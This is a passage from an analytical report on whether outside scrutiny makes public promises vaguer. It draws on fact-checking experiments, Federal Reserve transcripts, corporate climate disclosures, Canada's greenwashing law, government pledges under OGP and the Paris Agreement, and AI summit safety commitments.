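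The second and third groups behaved alike, so Nyhan and Reifler combined them. PolitiFact or a media report questioned the accuracy of 2.8% of these legislators, compared with 1.3% of those who got the warning. The relative difference is large, but it comes from only 22 legislators in the combined group and 5 in the warned group. The p-value of 0.028 is from a one-sided test, which looked only for a reduction. A two-sided p-value would be just above the usual 5% limit.

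The warned legislators remained about as publicly visible as the others, appearing in about as many news articles and keeping websites of about the same length. However, Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge in a footnote that the warned legislators may have made fewer specific factual claims. A reviewer had raised this possibility, but they did not test it. PolitiFact rated nearly the same share of legislators in each group, which is slight evidence against a shift toward vaguer claims. But it rated only 26 legislators, so this comparison could have missed even a substantial shift.

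### When the Federal Reserve learned it was on the record

The Federal Reserve's experience comes closer to showing what happens when monitoring begins. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 most members discovered that staff had kept typed transcripts all along, and the Fed soon agreed to publish the old ones after a five-year delay. Members could safely assume that it would publish future ones too. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

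*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compares what 19 members said in the four years before and after the discovery. It looks separately at the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, and the discussion of interest rate policy, where they react to the chairman's proposal. Members used 53% more numbers when discussing the economy and 45% more when discussing policy. In the policy discussion they also spoke at greater length but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Greenspan was partly right, in that the debate became more scripted, but it also became more quantitative.

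These comparisons can't isolate the effect of publicity, because the economy was changing and the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation left to make. After the discovery, newcomers' use of numbers rose relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, by 48% of the earlier average in the economic discussion and 78% in the policy discussion. In the policy discussion, newcomers also made fewer statements, asked fewer questions, covered a narrower range of topics and became less likely to voice dissent from Greenspan's proposal, relative to those veterans.

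The 48% figure is somewhat doubtful. When Hansen and colleagues reran the analysis with a made-up discovery date in October 1990, they got almost the same figure for the economic discussion, though it was not statistically significant and they attributed it to noise. The result for the policy discussion is more convincing because the made-up date produced a change in the opposite direction.

Newcomers dissented less but apparently gained influence, since the topics they raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, went on to discuss. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra preparation outweighed the loss of candour. The main lesson for the monitoring hypothesis is that the same people can become more specific and more cautious at once. Citing last month's inflation figure makes a member look well prepared at little risk, but opposing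 the chairman on the record is riskier, and newcomers did it less.

Reputation may also determine whether a speaker becomes vaguer or more precise under pressure. *Measuring Unmeasurability*, a student dissertation on Singapore's parliament, studies pressure from elections, not from fact-checkers. It measures vagueness directly, using a language model to paraphrase members' hedged claims and calculating how much the paraphrases differ in meaning. After officials redrew constituency boundaries, members who lost reliably favourable voters became vaguer by 0.15 standard deviations. Those who gained voters with no attachment to them became more precise by 0.13 standard deviations, although that change was not statistically significant on its own. The dissertation's explanation is that vagueness leaves voters' opinions unchanged, which helps only a politician they already like. If developers behave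 similarly, trusted ones might become vaguer under scrutiny while distrusted ones add detail, and an average across companies would hide both changes.

### Facts and promises

The Italian politicians' clearest responses to fact-checking were to make fewer false claims and, less certainly, to say less overall. That is a fairly good outcome for facts, because the public loses nothing when a politician stops repeating a claim that was false from the start, such as one about the value of an airline brand. The equivalent for safety promises would be a developer deleting its commitments or making no new ones. That would be removal rather than vaguer wording, and it could leave the public worse off, because even a promise that a developer eventually breaks may have led to some useful testing and helped outsiders know what to look for.

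The Italian data also can't show whether promises became more or less specific. Pagella Politica checks statements against existing facts, so the classifier would probably have counted most promises about the future as unverifiable. If a politician had replaced a false statistic with a promise to create 10,000 jobs by December, the new statement would have been classed as less checkable, even though it would have made the politician much easier to hold to account in January.

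We also can't conclude from the Federal Reserve's shift to numbers that a monitored company will put more of them in its promises. Last month's inflation figure is already settled, whereas a company may miss a target it has promised to meet. Corporate climate pledges are a closer comparison because they contain targets and dates that companies may miss, and outsiders have been scoring them for years.

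## Company climate pledges and codes of conduct under outside scrutiny

Companies made public promises about their emissions long before AI developers published safety frameworks, and investors, rating agencies, campaigners and journalists all check those promises to some degree. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. Researchers can compare the wording of these pledges across thousands of companies and many years, which nobody can yet do for AI. But these researchers have no lottery like Pagella Politica's, so most of their results are correlations.

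### Climate reports became vaguer

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, measured the vagueness of climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports. The reports came from about 1,500 large companies in the MSCI World stock index and covered 2010 to 2020. A language model did the reading, in four steps:

1. The researchers took a small general-purpose language model and trained it further on about two million paragraphs from climate news, research abstracts and company reports.
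2. They and a group of finance students labelled 1,320 climate paragraphs by hand as specific or non-specific. The model learned from 1,000 of these, and the other 320 served as a test.
3. The model picked out the paragraphs in each annual report that contained climate commitments, and judged whether each one was specific.
4. The researchers divided the number of non-specific commitment paragraphs by the number of all commitment paragraphs.

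They call the result the cheap talk index. A company with 40 commitment paragraphs, 26 of them non-specific, would score 0.65.

The index measures how much detail a paragraph contains, which isn't quite the same as whether an outsider could check the promise. The *Dataset Card for climate_specificity*, which documents the hand-labelled paragraphs, includes an example that annotators marked as specific even though it only explains which indirect emissions a company counts and makes no promise. A vague promise surrounded by such details could easily be mistaken for a specific one.

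Bingler and colleagues found that climate commitments grew by nearly 20% over the decade, while non-specific commitments grew by almost 80% relative to specific ones.

*What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (Hajin Kim, 2026) reports a similar trend in a larger American dataset of more than 15,000 sustainability documents, issued by over 2,100 companies between 1998 and 2023. The average report became less specific, less quantitative and more promotional. New companies with thin reports account for some of the change, but specificity and quantitative content also declined within companies that had been reporting for years.

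Neither trend proves that companies loosened their promises. Sustainability reports became much longer, and a report that keeps 100 specific sentences and adds 100 general ones will look half as specific. Companies also used more data tables as their prose became less quantitative, so some numbers may have moved from the prose into the tables. A fair test would follow the same promise from one year to the next, as Zhu does for AI frameworks.

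Hajin Kim's explanation depends more on what outsiders can easily see than on companies' fear of being caught. Outsiders can answer yes or no to whether a company publishes a report or adopts a well-known reporting standard. Staying silent looks bad, so companies quickly complied. There is much less agreement about how specific or candid a report should be, so outsiders have less basis for criticizing one that is neither. If this is right, trackers that check only whether a document exists will lead companies to publish documents, but those documents may still become less informative.

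### Which outsiders are asking

Bingler and colleagues also compared three initiatives that expose companies to outsiders in different ways. The table gives the estimates from their presentation of the study, in percentage points of the cheap talk index.

| Initiative | What the company faces | Difference in vague share | Same, adjusted for company finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Action 100+ | A coalition of investors presses selected companies directly | −6.3 | −3.6 |
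| Science Based Targets initiative | A third party verifies the company's target | −0.9, not significant | +0.1, not significant |
| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) | The company declares support for a set of reporting recommendations | +3.5 | +3.9 |

The companies under the most direct pressure had the least vague commitments, the opposite of what the monitoring hypothesis predicts. An investor who finds a promise too loose can keep asking the company what it means. In the model of the monitored promise, such an investor acts like a tracker that marks down loose wording. Companies that declare support for the TCFD get credit without facing such questions, and they wrote more vaguely.

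These comparisons can't show that investors caused the difference. They adjust for a company's country, and for its sector in each year, but not for how each company wrote before it joined an initiative or became a target. Climate Action 100+ does not choose its targets at random, and the companies it chose may already have had more detailed climate plans.

The TCFD result looks especially weak. Hajin Kim and her colleagues compared companies before and after they adopted the TCFD recommendations, using companies that had not yet adopted them as the baseline. Adopters' reports became less promotional and disclosed more negative news. The two studies used different documents and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But Kim's study makes the better comparison, and it gives little reason to think that supporting the TCFD makes a company vaguer. More likely, vaguer companies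 were more eager to declare support.

Bingler and colleagues found that companies with more negative news coverage of environmental incidents had a larger share of vague commitments, whereas investor pressure had the opposite association. They suggest that companies use vague commitments to repair their reputations. However, a larger share of vague commitments also predicted more controversy the following year, so badly run companies may tend to have both vague commitments and bad press.

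After a news story about a spill, a company needs to say something reassuring, but nobody has to follow up on what it says. When investors ask a question, the company has to answer about a plan. Among AI trackers, Watchtower is more like the press, while SaferAI is more like the investors.

### Bad news in difficult language

Companies may also change their language when an outside scorer asks for information they would prefer to withhold. CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends companies an environmental questionnaire and rates their answers. Fabrizio and Kim (2019), in *Reluctant Disclosure and Transparency*, found that companies with bad news to report wrote answers that were harder to understand. According to the Gabelli School's *Faculty Research*, the sample was about 1,000 submissions from more than 50 countries, and the signs of obfuscation were longer sentences, complex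 words, technical terms and jargon.

The tactic worked, in that negative information lowered a company's rating by less when the company had reported it in more difficult language. CDP apparently hesitated to penalise what it couldn't clearly interpret. Any scorer that does this gives companies an incentive to be unclear.

Difficult language isn't necessarily vague, though. "Market-based Scope 2 emissions fell 4.2% against a restated 2014 baseline" would count as jargon, yet a specialist could check it. The study also compares companies that have more to hide with companies that have less, but all of them were answering the same questionnaire, so it does not show how they would have written if CDP had not been scoring them.

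*Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) gets closer to isolating the effect of exposure. American factories must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public inventory run by the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency added chemicals to the list between 2011 and 2019, which made companies that used them appear to pollute more even if their pollution hadn't changed. The study matched these companies with others in the same industry that had no new chemicals to report, and followed both groups for five years before and after each addition.

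The measure of evasiveness comes from companies' conference calls with investors. It counts the words associated with deception within ten words of each environmental term, subtracts those associated with truthfulness, and adjusts for the length of the call. "Deception" is a strong word for what this captures. One example given of high deception is a chief executive's update on renewable energy, in which he made the vague but hardly dishonest statement that his company was "continuing to make progress".

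The affected companies' scores rose by 0.037 relative to the others, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. The rise was 0.064 in the first two years and had disappeared by the third to fifth years. In the two years before the change, however, their scores had been 0.050 below what the comparison group would predict. That gap could be due to chance, but it suggests that some of the later rise was a return to normal.

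If the effect is real, exposure made companies more evasive only temporarily, which doesn't fit well with the idea that tracking gradually makes wording vaguer. The study also found that companies with more toxic emissions for their size were more evasive in the first half of the following year, before their figures became public, but not in the second half. Evasive wording seems to be most useful before outsiders have figures to compare it with.

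The link between pollution and evasiveness was clear among companies with above-average institutional ownership but not significant among the rest, which suggests that more attention does not always help. Large shareholders may give a company more reason to sound clean without asking the kind of questions that Climate Action 100+ asks.

### When silence is safer than half the truth

Outside pressure can also make a company say less. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models a company that may publicise its good environmental results while hiding its bad ones, and an activist who may audit it and punish it for doing so.

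Suppose a company has cut its water use but increased its emissions. In this invented example, publishing both facts earns it 4 points of public goodwill, publishing only the water figure earns 8, and publishing nothing earns 5, because the public assumes that a silent company may not have measured anything. With no activist, the company publishes only the water figure. Now suppose an activist has a 50% chance of exposing the omission, and exposure would take away 10 points. The expected value of publishing only the water figure falls to 3, so the company does best by publishing nothing. The activist has stopped the greenwashing, but the public now learns nothing about the company's water use or emissions.

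The outcome depends on how the public treats silence. If people assume the worst about a company that publishes nothing, so that silence earns only 2 points, the same threat leads the company to publish both facts. In the working-paper version, Lyon and Maxwell (2006) describe the bad outcome as punishment that "backfires". In their model, disclosure also does not consistently rise or fall with how clean the public expects a company to be.

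Staying silent is riskier for AI developers that agreed in Seoul to publish frameworks than for those that never signed, because the signatories can't pretend they have nothing to report.

### Canada's greenwashing law

In June 2024, Canada amended its Competition Act through Bill C-59. National Magazine's *Going after greenwashing* explains that the law required companies to base environmental claims on "adequate and proper tests" or "internationally recognized methodologies", and gave private parties a right to bring cases. The Logic adds that the company making a claim had to prove it.

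The best-known response came from Pathways Alliance, a group of Canada's six largest oil sands companies. CTV News' *Pathways oilsands group removes website content over anti-greenwashing rules* reports that these companies had publicly committed to net-zero emissions from production by 2050 and spent millions of dollars advertising their climate efforts. As the bill was about to become law, the group deleted everything on its website except a notice. Pathways Alliance (2024) blamed uncertainty about the new rules and said the deletion did not reflect doubt about the truth of its claims. Other oil and gas companies removed material or added disclaimers, according to Corporate Knights' *Canada’s new greenwashing ban rattles fossil fuel industry*.

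With the disclaimers, companies moved towards hedging, but they mainly responded by writing less. Similarly, senders in the Munich experiment chose silence more often when they had to be precise.

The case has no comparison group, but the law almost certainly caused the deletion, given the timing and Pathways' own explanation. The Competition Bureau was already investigating Pathways over its environmental claims, but the group left them online until the legal risk increased. The new law made the consequences of an unsupported claim more serious and also allowed more people to challenge one, so it is impossible to tell from this case which change mattered more.

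It is much less clear what the deletion reveals about Pathways' plans. Emilia Belliveau of the campaign group Environmental Defence argued in *Statement by Emilia Belliveau, Energy Transition Program Manager* that Pathways had no evidence for its claims about carbon capture. In a later statement, *Canada’s Competition Act amendments*, Pathways Alliance said it was still working on its proposed carbon capture network and feared "meritless litigation".

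If the group's account is accurate, this was greenhushing, which means keeping quiet about an environmental goal that a company still holds. Greenhushing differs from vagueness because the goal may remain precise inside the company, with a number and a deadline for staff to meet. It also differs from dropping a promise, but outsiders usually can't tell the two apart because in both cases the company stops mentioning the goal. A vague promise stays public, so people can criticise it and ask for details.

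Greenhushing can make a company's climate claims look more specific. Suppose a company has ten vague claims and five specific ones, and its lawyers delete eight of the vague ones. The share of vague claims falls from 67% to 29%, but the public has gained no new information. A study that measured only the wording of the remaining claims would record this as progress.

The Competition Bureau published guidelines on Canada's anti-greenwashing provisions in June 2025, but Pathways Alliance objected that they did not bind private litigants. In the 2025 federal budget, the government blamed the provisions for "investment uncertainty", according to MLT Aikins' *Proposed Legislation Would Scale Back Anti-greenwashing Provisions In Competition Act*. MLT Aikins' *Federal Government Narrows Scope Of The Competition Act's Anti-greenwashing Provisions* (2026) reports that Parliament has since narrowed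 them through Bill C-15, which has received royal assent. Companies must still substantiate their claims and avoid misleading people, according to the law firm Osler.

The narrower law makes it possible to test why companies stopped publicizing their climate goals. Those that still held their goals should start publicizing them again, with roughly the old numbers and dates, while any that never had evidence for their claims should stay quiet or return with weaker ones.

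### Targets that nobody followed up

Most climate targets have faced far less scrutiny than Pathways did. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. They found that 88 companies missed their targets, while more than three times as many, 320 (31%), had targets that disappeared.

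Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) found no mention of Finnair's 2020 climate target in the airline's financial statements for that year. Finnair had replaced that target, which was due, with new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Both have a quantity and a date, so the airline's promises had not become vaguer.

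The media covered only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, according to Lu's (2025) summary of the research. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change afterwards in share prices, media sentiment, environmental scores or environment-related shareholder proposals. With only 88 failures, they could have missed a small penalty, but they would probably have detected a large one. By contrast, media sentiment and environmental scores had improved significantly after companies announced the targets.

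Companies can also avoid press coverage fairly well by letting a target disappear. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of the same research, says journalists were more likely to report outcomes that companies had disclosed themselves than to investigate independently. A tracker that keeps its own copy of each promise, as the Midas Project does with AI policies, removes this advantage.

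The 2020 targets fit the prediction that promises will be precise when few people are checking, which gives the monitoring hypothesis some indirect support. That support is weak, however, because the sample includes only promises with an end date. It would have left out companies that responded to scrutiny by promising to "reduce emissions over time".

### A disinformation code with fixed wording

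In the cases so far, each company wrote its own promises. Under the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation, online platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and others instead signed a shared text. Since 2022 it has contained 43 commitments and 128 specific measures, according to Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *The Code*. The European Commission explains that each signatory filed a document listing the commitments and measures it accepted. A platform could therefore promise less without negotiating softer wording, either by withdrawing from a commitment or by leaving the code altogether, as X did in 2023.

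In July 2025, the code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Signing remained voluntary, but the European Commission made full adherence a benchmark for judging whether the largest platforms comply with the law. Their commitments under the code also became part of the annual independent audit that the law requires.

Major platforms cut back their fact-checking commitments, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. The text of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation was the same in 2025 as in 2022, apart from technical amendments and small changes to the preamble. Platforms made fewer promises, with no sign that the promises became vaguer. Agence Europe connects the cuts to a planned move from professional fact-checking to "community notes", so conduct was changing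 along with the promises. This differs from greenhushing, in which a company quietly continues work it no longer advertises.

The evidence is mixed on whether approaching legal duties drove the platforms away. X had left two years earlier. Politics is a plausible rival explanation, since Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* argues against the idea that the cuts protected free speech. Agence Europe calls it a paradox that the platforms supported bringing a separate code on online hate under the same law. If they had mainly wanted to avoid legally audited promises, one would expect them to have resisted that too. Something about fact-checking, such as its cost or political unpopularity, probably also mattered.

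Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok stayed in the code and, according to the European Commission, reported on their work under it after the change. The quality of the monitoring was still a concern. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission and the board of national regulators had called on signatories to implement the code's "structural indicators".

The shared text made it easier for outsiders to see exactly which commitment a platform had dropped, because they could compare its old and new lists. AI developers each write their own frameworks, so they can weaken a commitment by changing a verb or a definition, which takes much closer reading to find.

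## Government pledges under international review

National governments, like AI developers, often write their own promises and revise them every few years. In two large schemes, the Open Government Partnership and the Paris Agreement on climate change, reviewers have recorded how specific the promises are, and the wording became more specific in both.

### How the Open Government Partnership rates wording

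The Open Government Partnership (OGP), founded in 2011, is a voluntary scheme in which governments promise reforms such as publishing budgets or protecting whistleblowers. Within ten years it had grown to 78 countries and 76 local governments, which had made more than 4,500 commitments (Falla Lopez, 2021, *OGP Vital Signs*). A country usually writes a new action plan every two years, in consultation with civil society groups. OGP's reviewing body, the Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM), then publishes reports on the plan.

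The Open Government Partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) scores each commitment on its clarity and delivery. *Open Government Partnership (OGP) by the Numbers* (Foti, 2019), which Foti wrote in 2014 as the IRM's director, describes four levels of specificity. The IRM later replaced these with a yes-or-no rating, and OGP's *Verifiability* explains how the old levels correspond to the new rating.

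| Original rating | What the wording contains | Under the later rating |
|---|---|---|
| High | Clear milestones that a reviewer can measure and verify | Verifiable |
| Medium | An activity that a reviewer can verify, but no milestones or deliverables | Verifiable |
| Low | An activity that a reader could measure with some interpretation | Not verifiable |
| None | Nothing that a reviewer could verify | Not verifiable |

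Foti quotes one government's promise of the "opening up of new areas for public service development and delivery" as an example of obscure wording. Vossler and Foti (2018), in *When More Is More*, suggest a much more specific promise, to "cut the backlog of Right to Information requests by 10%" in the first year. They prefer this to a promise to publish a review of what caused the backlog. A reviewer could check either promise, but a government could keep the second without answering any requests.

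The IRM also rates separately how much a commitment would change if the government carried it out. Its top two ratings are "moderate" and "transformative", and OGP calls commitments at either level ambitious. For several years the IRM gave a star to commitments that were specific, ambitious, relevant to open government and at least substantially complete, so a vague commitment could not earn one regardless of what the government later did.

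### Clearer promises, but not bolder ones

Many of the first commitments were loosely worded. Hudson (2014) found in the IRM's data that 41% were highly measurable, 30% reasonably measurable and 28% not very measurable. If the first two groups correspond to "high" and "medium", about 71% would have counted as verifiable under the later rule. Falla Lopez puts the figure at 96% for the most recent plans in his data, submitted in 2018 and 2019.

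The improvement seems to have started early. In October 2014, Foti told a Washington audience that 30 new plans contained more specific commitments than the previous plans (*OGP Sees Promise in New National Action Plans*, 2014). When Vossler and Foti examined why most commitments in the 2014–16 plans were poorly designed, they blamed low ambition in 71% of cases and a lack of specificity in only 10%. The IRM's director wrote in Open Government Partnership's *Beyond the Basics* that early commitments had been vague but that this had changed.

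Ambition did not improve in the same way. The share of commitments rated moderate or transformative fell from 55% in the mid-2010s to 41% in the latest plans, although Falla Lopez found that the drop was not statistically significant. The share that dealt with public accountability, for example by giving citizens a way to seek redress, fell from about a third in the first plans to less than a tenth in 2018 and 2019. If governments were retreating, they did so by making easier or safer promises that could still be checked.

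### Problems with the series

The 71% and 96% figures weight countries differently, so the rise between them is not like for like. Hudson counted commitments, so a country with 50 of them influenced the result ten times as much as a country with five. Falla Lopez averaged across action plans and gave countries equal weight.

The switch to a yes-or-no rating causes a more serious problem. Open Government Partnership (2019) shows the IRM already using "verifiable" in its reports on the 2017–19 plans. Under this rating, a government could delete the milestones from every commitment in its plan, lowering them all from "high" to "medium", and still score 100%. The series can show that governments stopped writing empty promises, but not whether they kept adding dates and quantities, which are often the details in dispute for AI frameworks.

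Plans also got shorter. OGP's steering committee urged countries to include no more than 20 commitments from 2018, and the average fell to 15 that year. A government that dropped its vaguest commitments would have raised its verifiable share without rewording the others, just as a company can make its climate claims look more specific by deleting the vague ones.

The ambition ratings are also hard to compare over time. In 2015 the IRM raised the minimum ambition rating for a star from "moderate" to "transformative", and its reviewers apparently became stricter about what they called transformative. In 2021 it introduced a new method for rating ambition. So the evidence that promises became less ambitious is weaker than the evidence that they became clearer.

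### Did the reviews make the promises clearer?

The order of events is consistent with review making the plans clearer. Governments wrote their first plans before the IRM had reported on anyone. Before the official review phase began, Global Integrity, a nonprofit, examined whether those plans were specific, measurable and time-bound. The clearer plans came after the first IRM reports. However, governments knew from the start that a review was coming, so they wrote even the first plans with some scrutiny in mind.

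The effect of the reviews is harder to separate from that of the help that came with them. OGP staff had been informally encouraging countries to write more measurable commitments, and later gave them templates and comments on drafts. The IRM also runs workshops. An official from the Asia-Pacific, quoted in Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Accountability Report (2024-2025)*, said the IRM's standards had "significantly helped agencies frame better their commitment proposals". Some of the early vagueness probably came from inexperience, which coaching could have fixed without public ratings.

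Governments that follow all of the IRM's recommendations have more ambitious plans than those that follow none, by about 26 percentage points. But Falla Lopez thinks the recommendations themselves are unlikely to be the cause. Governments that take the advice probably care more about open government, or have more staff to work on it.

Even with these doubts, the OGP record fits poorly with the monitoring hypothesis. The IRM publicly reports broken promises, which should encourage governments to hedge, but they wrote more checkable promises. The most likely reason is that the IRM also marked down loose wording, like the text-scoring tracker in the illustrative model. Governments also had less to gain from hedging than a company facing a fine, because a missed commitment leads to little beyond an unflattering report.

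The United States is a counterexample. A draft of Open Government Partnership's *United States Action Plan Review 2022–2024* (2023) found that 19 of the country's 36 commitments lacked specific activities or sufficient detail. One of them, on equity plans for federal agencies, included the statement that over 90 agencies were already implementing such plans. The Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) rated it "not verifiable", according to Open Government Partnership's *Develop and Implement Agency Equity Action Plans (US0128)*. This was the country's fifth plan, and after more than a decade of membership it was still making commitments that could not be checked.

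The vagueness may owe more to how officials drafted the plan than to fear of the reviewers. The final *United States Action Plan Review 2022–2024* (2024) describes a plan that officials developed mostly from the top down, with many commitments taken from existing initiatives or required by law. Officials who reuse current programmes in an international plan have little reason to add milestones. According to Open Government Partnership's *United States Results Report 2022–2024* (2025), the government later set up a secretariat and a forum that helped to clarify the commitments, but the second Trump administration reversed or weakened some of the progress.

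### The Paris Agreement's rules on clarity

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution or NDC, and submits a new one every five years. Other countries need certain details to understand a pledge, such as the level from which a cut is measured. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and promises a 30% cut by 2035. A cut from today's level would bring its emissions down to 70 million tonnes, but a cut from a forecast of 160 million would let them rise to 112 million.

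The agreement therefore requires countries to supply the information necessary for "clarity, transparency and understanding". This rule was itself vague at first. In 2015 countries decided that the information "may include, as appropriate" details such as a base year, a time frame and the sectors covered. In 2018 they agreed a detailed list and made it mandatory from the second pledge onwards.

Most countries now meet the clarity requirement on paper. UNFCCC (2024), the UN's climate secretariat, found that 95% of countries had provided the clarity information and 94% had set a quantified target for limiting emissions. How much of the economy a target covers also matters, since a precise target for power stations gives no information about plans for farms or cars. The *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (UNFCCC, 2025) found that 89% of the 64 countries with new pledges had economy-wide targets, up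 from 81% in their previous pledges.

That increase amounts to about five countries. The 64 countries produced only about 30% of global emissions in 2019, and the UNFCCC warns against drawing worldwide conclusions from them. By the end of 2025, 128 countries with about 78% of emissions had submitted pledges, according to UNDP's *NDC Insights* (2026), so the early count missed many of the largest emitters. The "previous" pledge was often an update from around 2021, so the comparison leaves out any improvement between the original pledges and those updates.

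The new pledges were less consistent where the rule required an explanation instead of a number. Countries must now say how their pledge takes account of the global stocktake, a five-yearly assessment of the world's progress. C2ES's *How the Global Stocktake Informs New National Climate Plans* (2025) found uneven results in the pledges submitted by August 2025. Hajin Kim's explanation for vague company reports also applies here. Outsiders can easily see whether a target has a number, but they may not agree on what a good explanation looks like.

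Numerical pledges can also be conditional. About two-thirds of the pledges in the 2025 count depended in part on conditions such as outside finance or technical support, but only about half of the countries put a figure on their total financial needs. If a country promises a 40% cut "with adequate support" without saying how much is adequate, and then misses the target, outsiders can't tell whether it broke its promise or never received the money.

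Quantified targets did not make the pledges demanding either. The 2024 pledges implied global emissions of about 51.5 billion tonnes in 2030, roughly the same as in 2019, according to the UNFCCC's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement*.

The Paris Agreement is a weaker test of the monitoring hypothesis than OGP because the reviews of delivery came so late. Countries had to file their first individual progress reports by the end of 2024, and experts only then began to review them. By that time, nearly every country had a quantified target. The improvement shows that governments will supply details when the rules call for them, but not how they write pledges after a reviewer has publicly found them behind schedule. The pledges due in 2030 will be better evidence.

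### Do governments keep precise promises?

Outsiders can't score vague promises, which makes them hard to compare with precise ones. Since 2021, the IRM has explicitly excluded unverifiable commitments from further assessment.

OGP's overall completion rate offers a rough way around the problem. Governments substantially or fully carried out about two-thirds of their commitments, and this share stayed roughly constant as the wording became clearer. If precision made promises much harder to keep, the rate should have fallen, unless governments offset the extra difficulty by promising less. Falla Lopez considers whether they chose easier commitments to complete more of them, and notes that completion did not rise as ambition fell.

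A high completion rate can also mean that governments promised what they were going to do anyway. Hudson found that 57% of the first OGP commitments repackaged existing ones. Vossler and Foti observed that some vaguely worded commitments still led to significant reforms. Five of the 20 commitments in the 2014–16 plans that produced "outstanding" early results had no star, though not necessarily because they were vague.

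The Paris timetable set a precise obligation that most governments missed. UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers* recalls a 2015 decision requiring countries to submit their pledges at least nine to twelve months before the relevant annual meeting, partly so that the secretariat can summarise them. For the November 2025 meeting, the deadline was February. By the end of September, only 64 of the agreement's 195 parties had submitted new pledges. Anyone could see which governments were late, but because lateness carried no real penalty, governments had little need to argue for a looser deadline. In the model of the monitored promise, even certain detection has no effect on wording if the penalty is close to zero.

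### Loose words that make agreement possible

Governments may also write loosely because everyone must agree to the text. In the final hours of the Paris summit, negotiators changed "shall" to "should" in a sentence on economy-wide targets for developed countries. The United States could not accept a new legal obligation, which might have required the Senate's approval. The change secured its agreement, without any reviewer having first caught a country breaking a pledge. The American objection was still partly about consequences, so the wish for agreement and the fear of being held to a promise are not entirely separate motives.

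A country doesn't need other governments' consent to the wording of its own pledge, and these are the pledges that became more specific. The clarity rules also apply to them, so sole authorship can't be the whole explanation. Still, a joint declaration from an AI summit could be vague simply because dozens of governments had to accept it. That wouldn't explain why a developer loosens its own safety framework, which has no co-signatories.

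## AI summit and White House commitments, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, companies have made pledges to governments about their own conduct on AI, and countries have signed joint declarations. Companies signed the three main pledges at the White House in July 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Countries signed declarations at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

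A fair comparison has to separate the texts that companies signed from those that governments signed. The Seoul company pledge is the most detailed of the seven texts, while the New Delhi declaration, which governments signed, probably has the least substance. Treating all seven as one series would therefore make the wording seem to have become much vaguer over time.

### Three company pledges

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
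|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 7 companies, 8 more in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | 16 companies, 4 more by March 2025 | 13 companies |
| Strongest verb | "Commit to" | "Commit not to" | "Commit to" |
| Named thresholds | None | Each company sets its own for "intolerable" risk | None |
| Deadline | None | The Paris summit, February 2025 | The Geneva summit, 2027, for usage statistics |
| Reporting duty | A report on each significant new model in scope | A safety framework, and public updates when the approach changes | Usage statistics, with progress reports through existing voluntary channels |
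| What an outsider could check | Whether the reports and rewards for finding flaws exist | Whether a framework exists and defines intolerable risk | Whether the statistics appear on time |

Some of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) are fairly specific. For every significant new model, companies promised a public report on its safety evaluations, its main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Each company could leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities that it decided would not be "responsible" to publish.

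The commitments' scope was a bigger loophole. Promises about particular models covered only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that released a model slightly weaker than its rival's best could argue that it did not have to publish a report. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the clause to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best, as Wang and colleagues point out. Adobe and Salesforce were unlikely to overtake GPT-4, so under the old clause they would have promised almost nothing about their models. The new clause committed them to more and was no vaguer than the old one.

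The Seoul pledge, which AGORA reproduces, was easier to check because it had a named actor, an action and a date. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and state what the company would do if a model reached them. If the company could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it committed not to develop or deploy the model. The drafters added that outsiders or companies should be able to tell when a model had breached a threshold, but they didn't specify who would assess this.

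The details are hedged. Companies "will" set thresholds, but they only "should" seek outside input on them, explain how they chose them and give examples of intolerable situations. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, compared with twice in the White House text. It qualifies risk assessments during training, the use of evaluation results, governments' input on thresholds and the sharing of confidential information. Companies can also withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of publishing it is "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They must explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company that involves none can comply by saying so.

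Tech Monitor noted that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. One company could call a model intolerable if it gave a novice modest help with a biological weapon, while another could do so only if the model could design a new pathogen unaided, and both would have kept their promise. An outsider could therefore check whether a company had published the right kind of document, but the pledge gave little basis for judging its contents.

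### The same promises in fewer words

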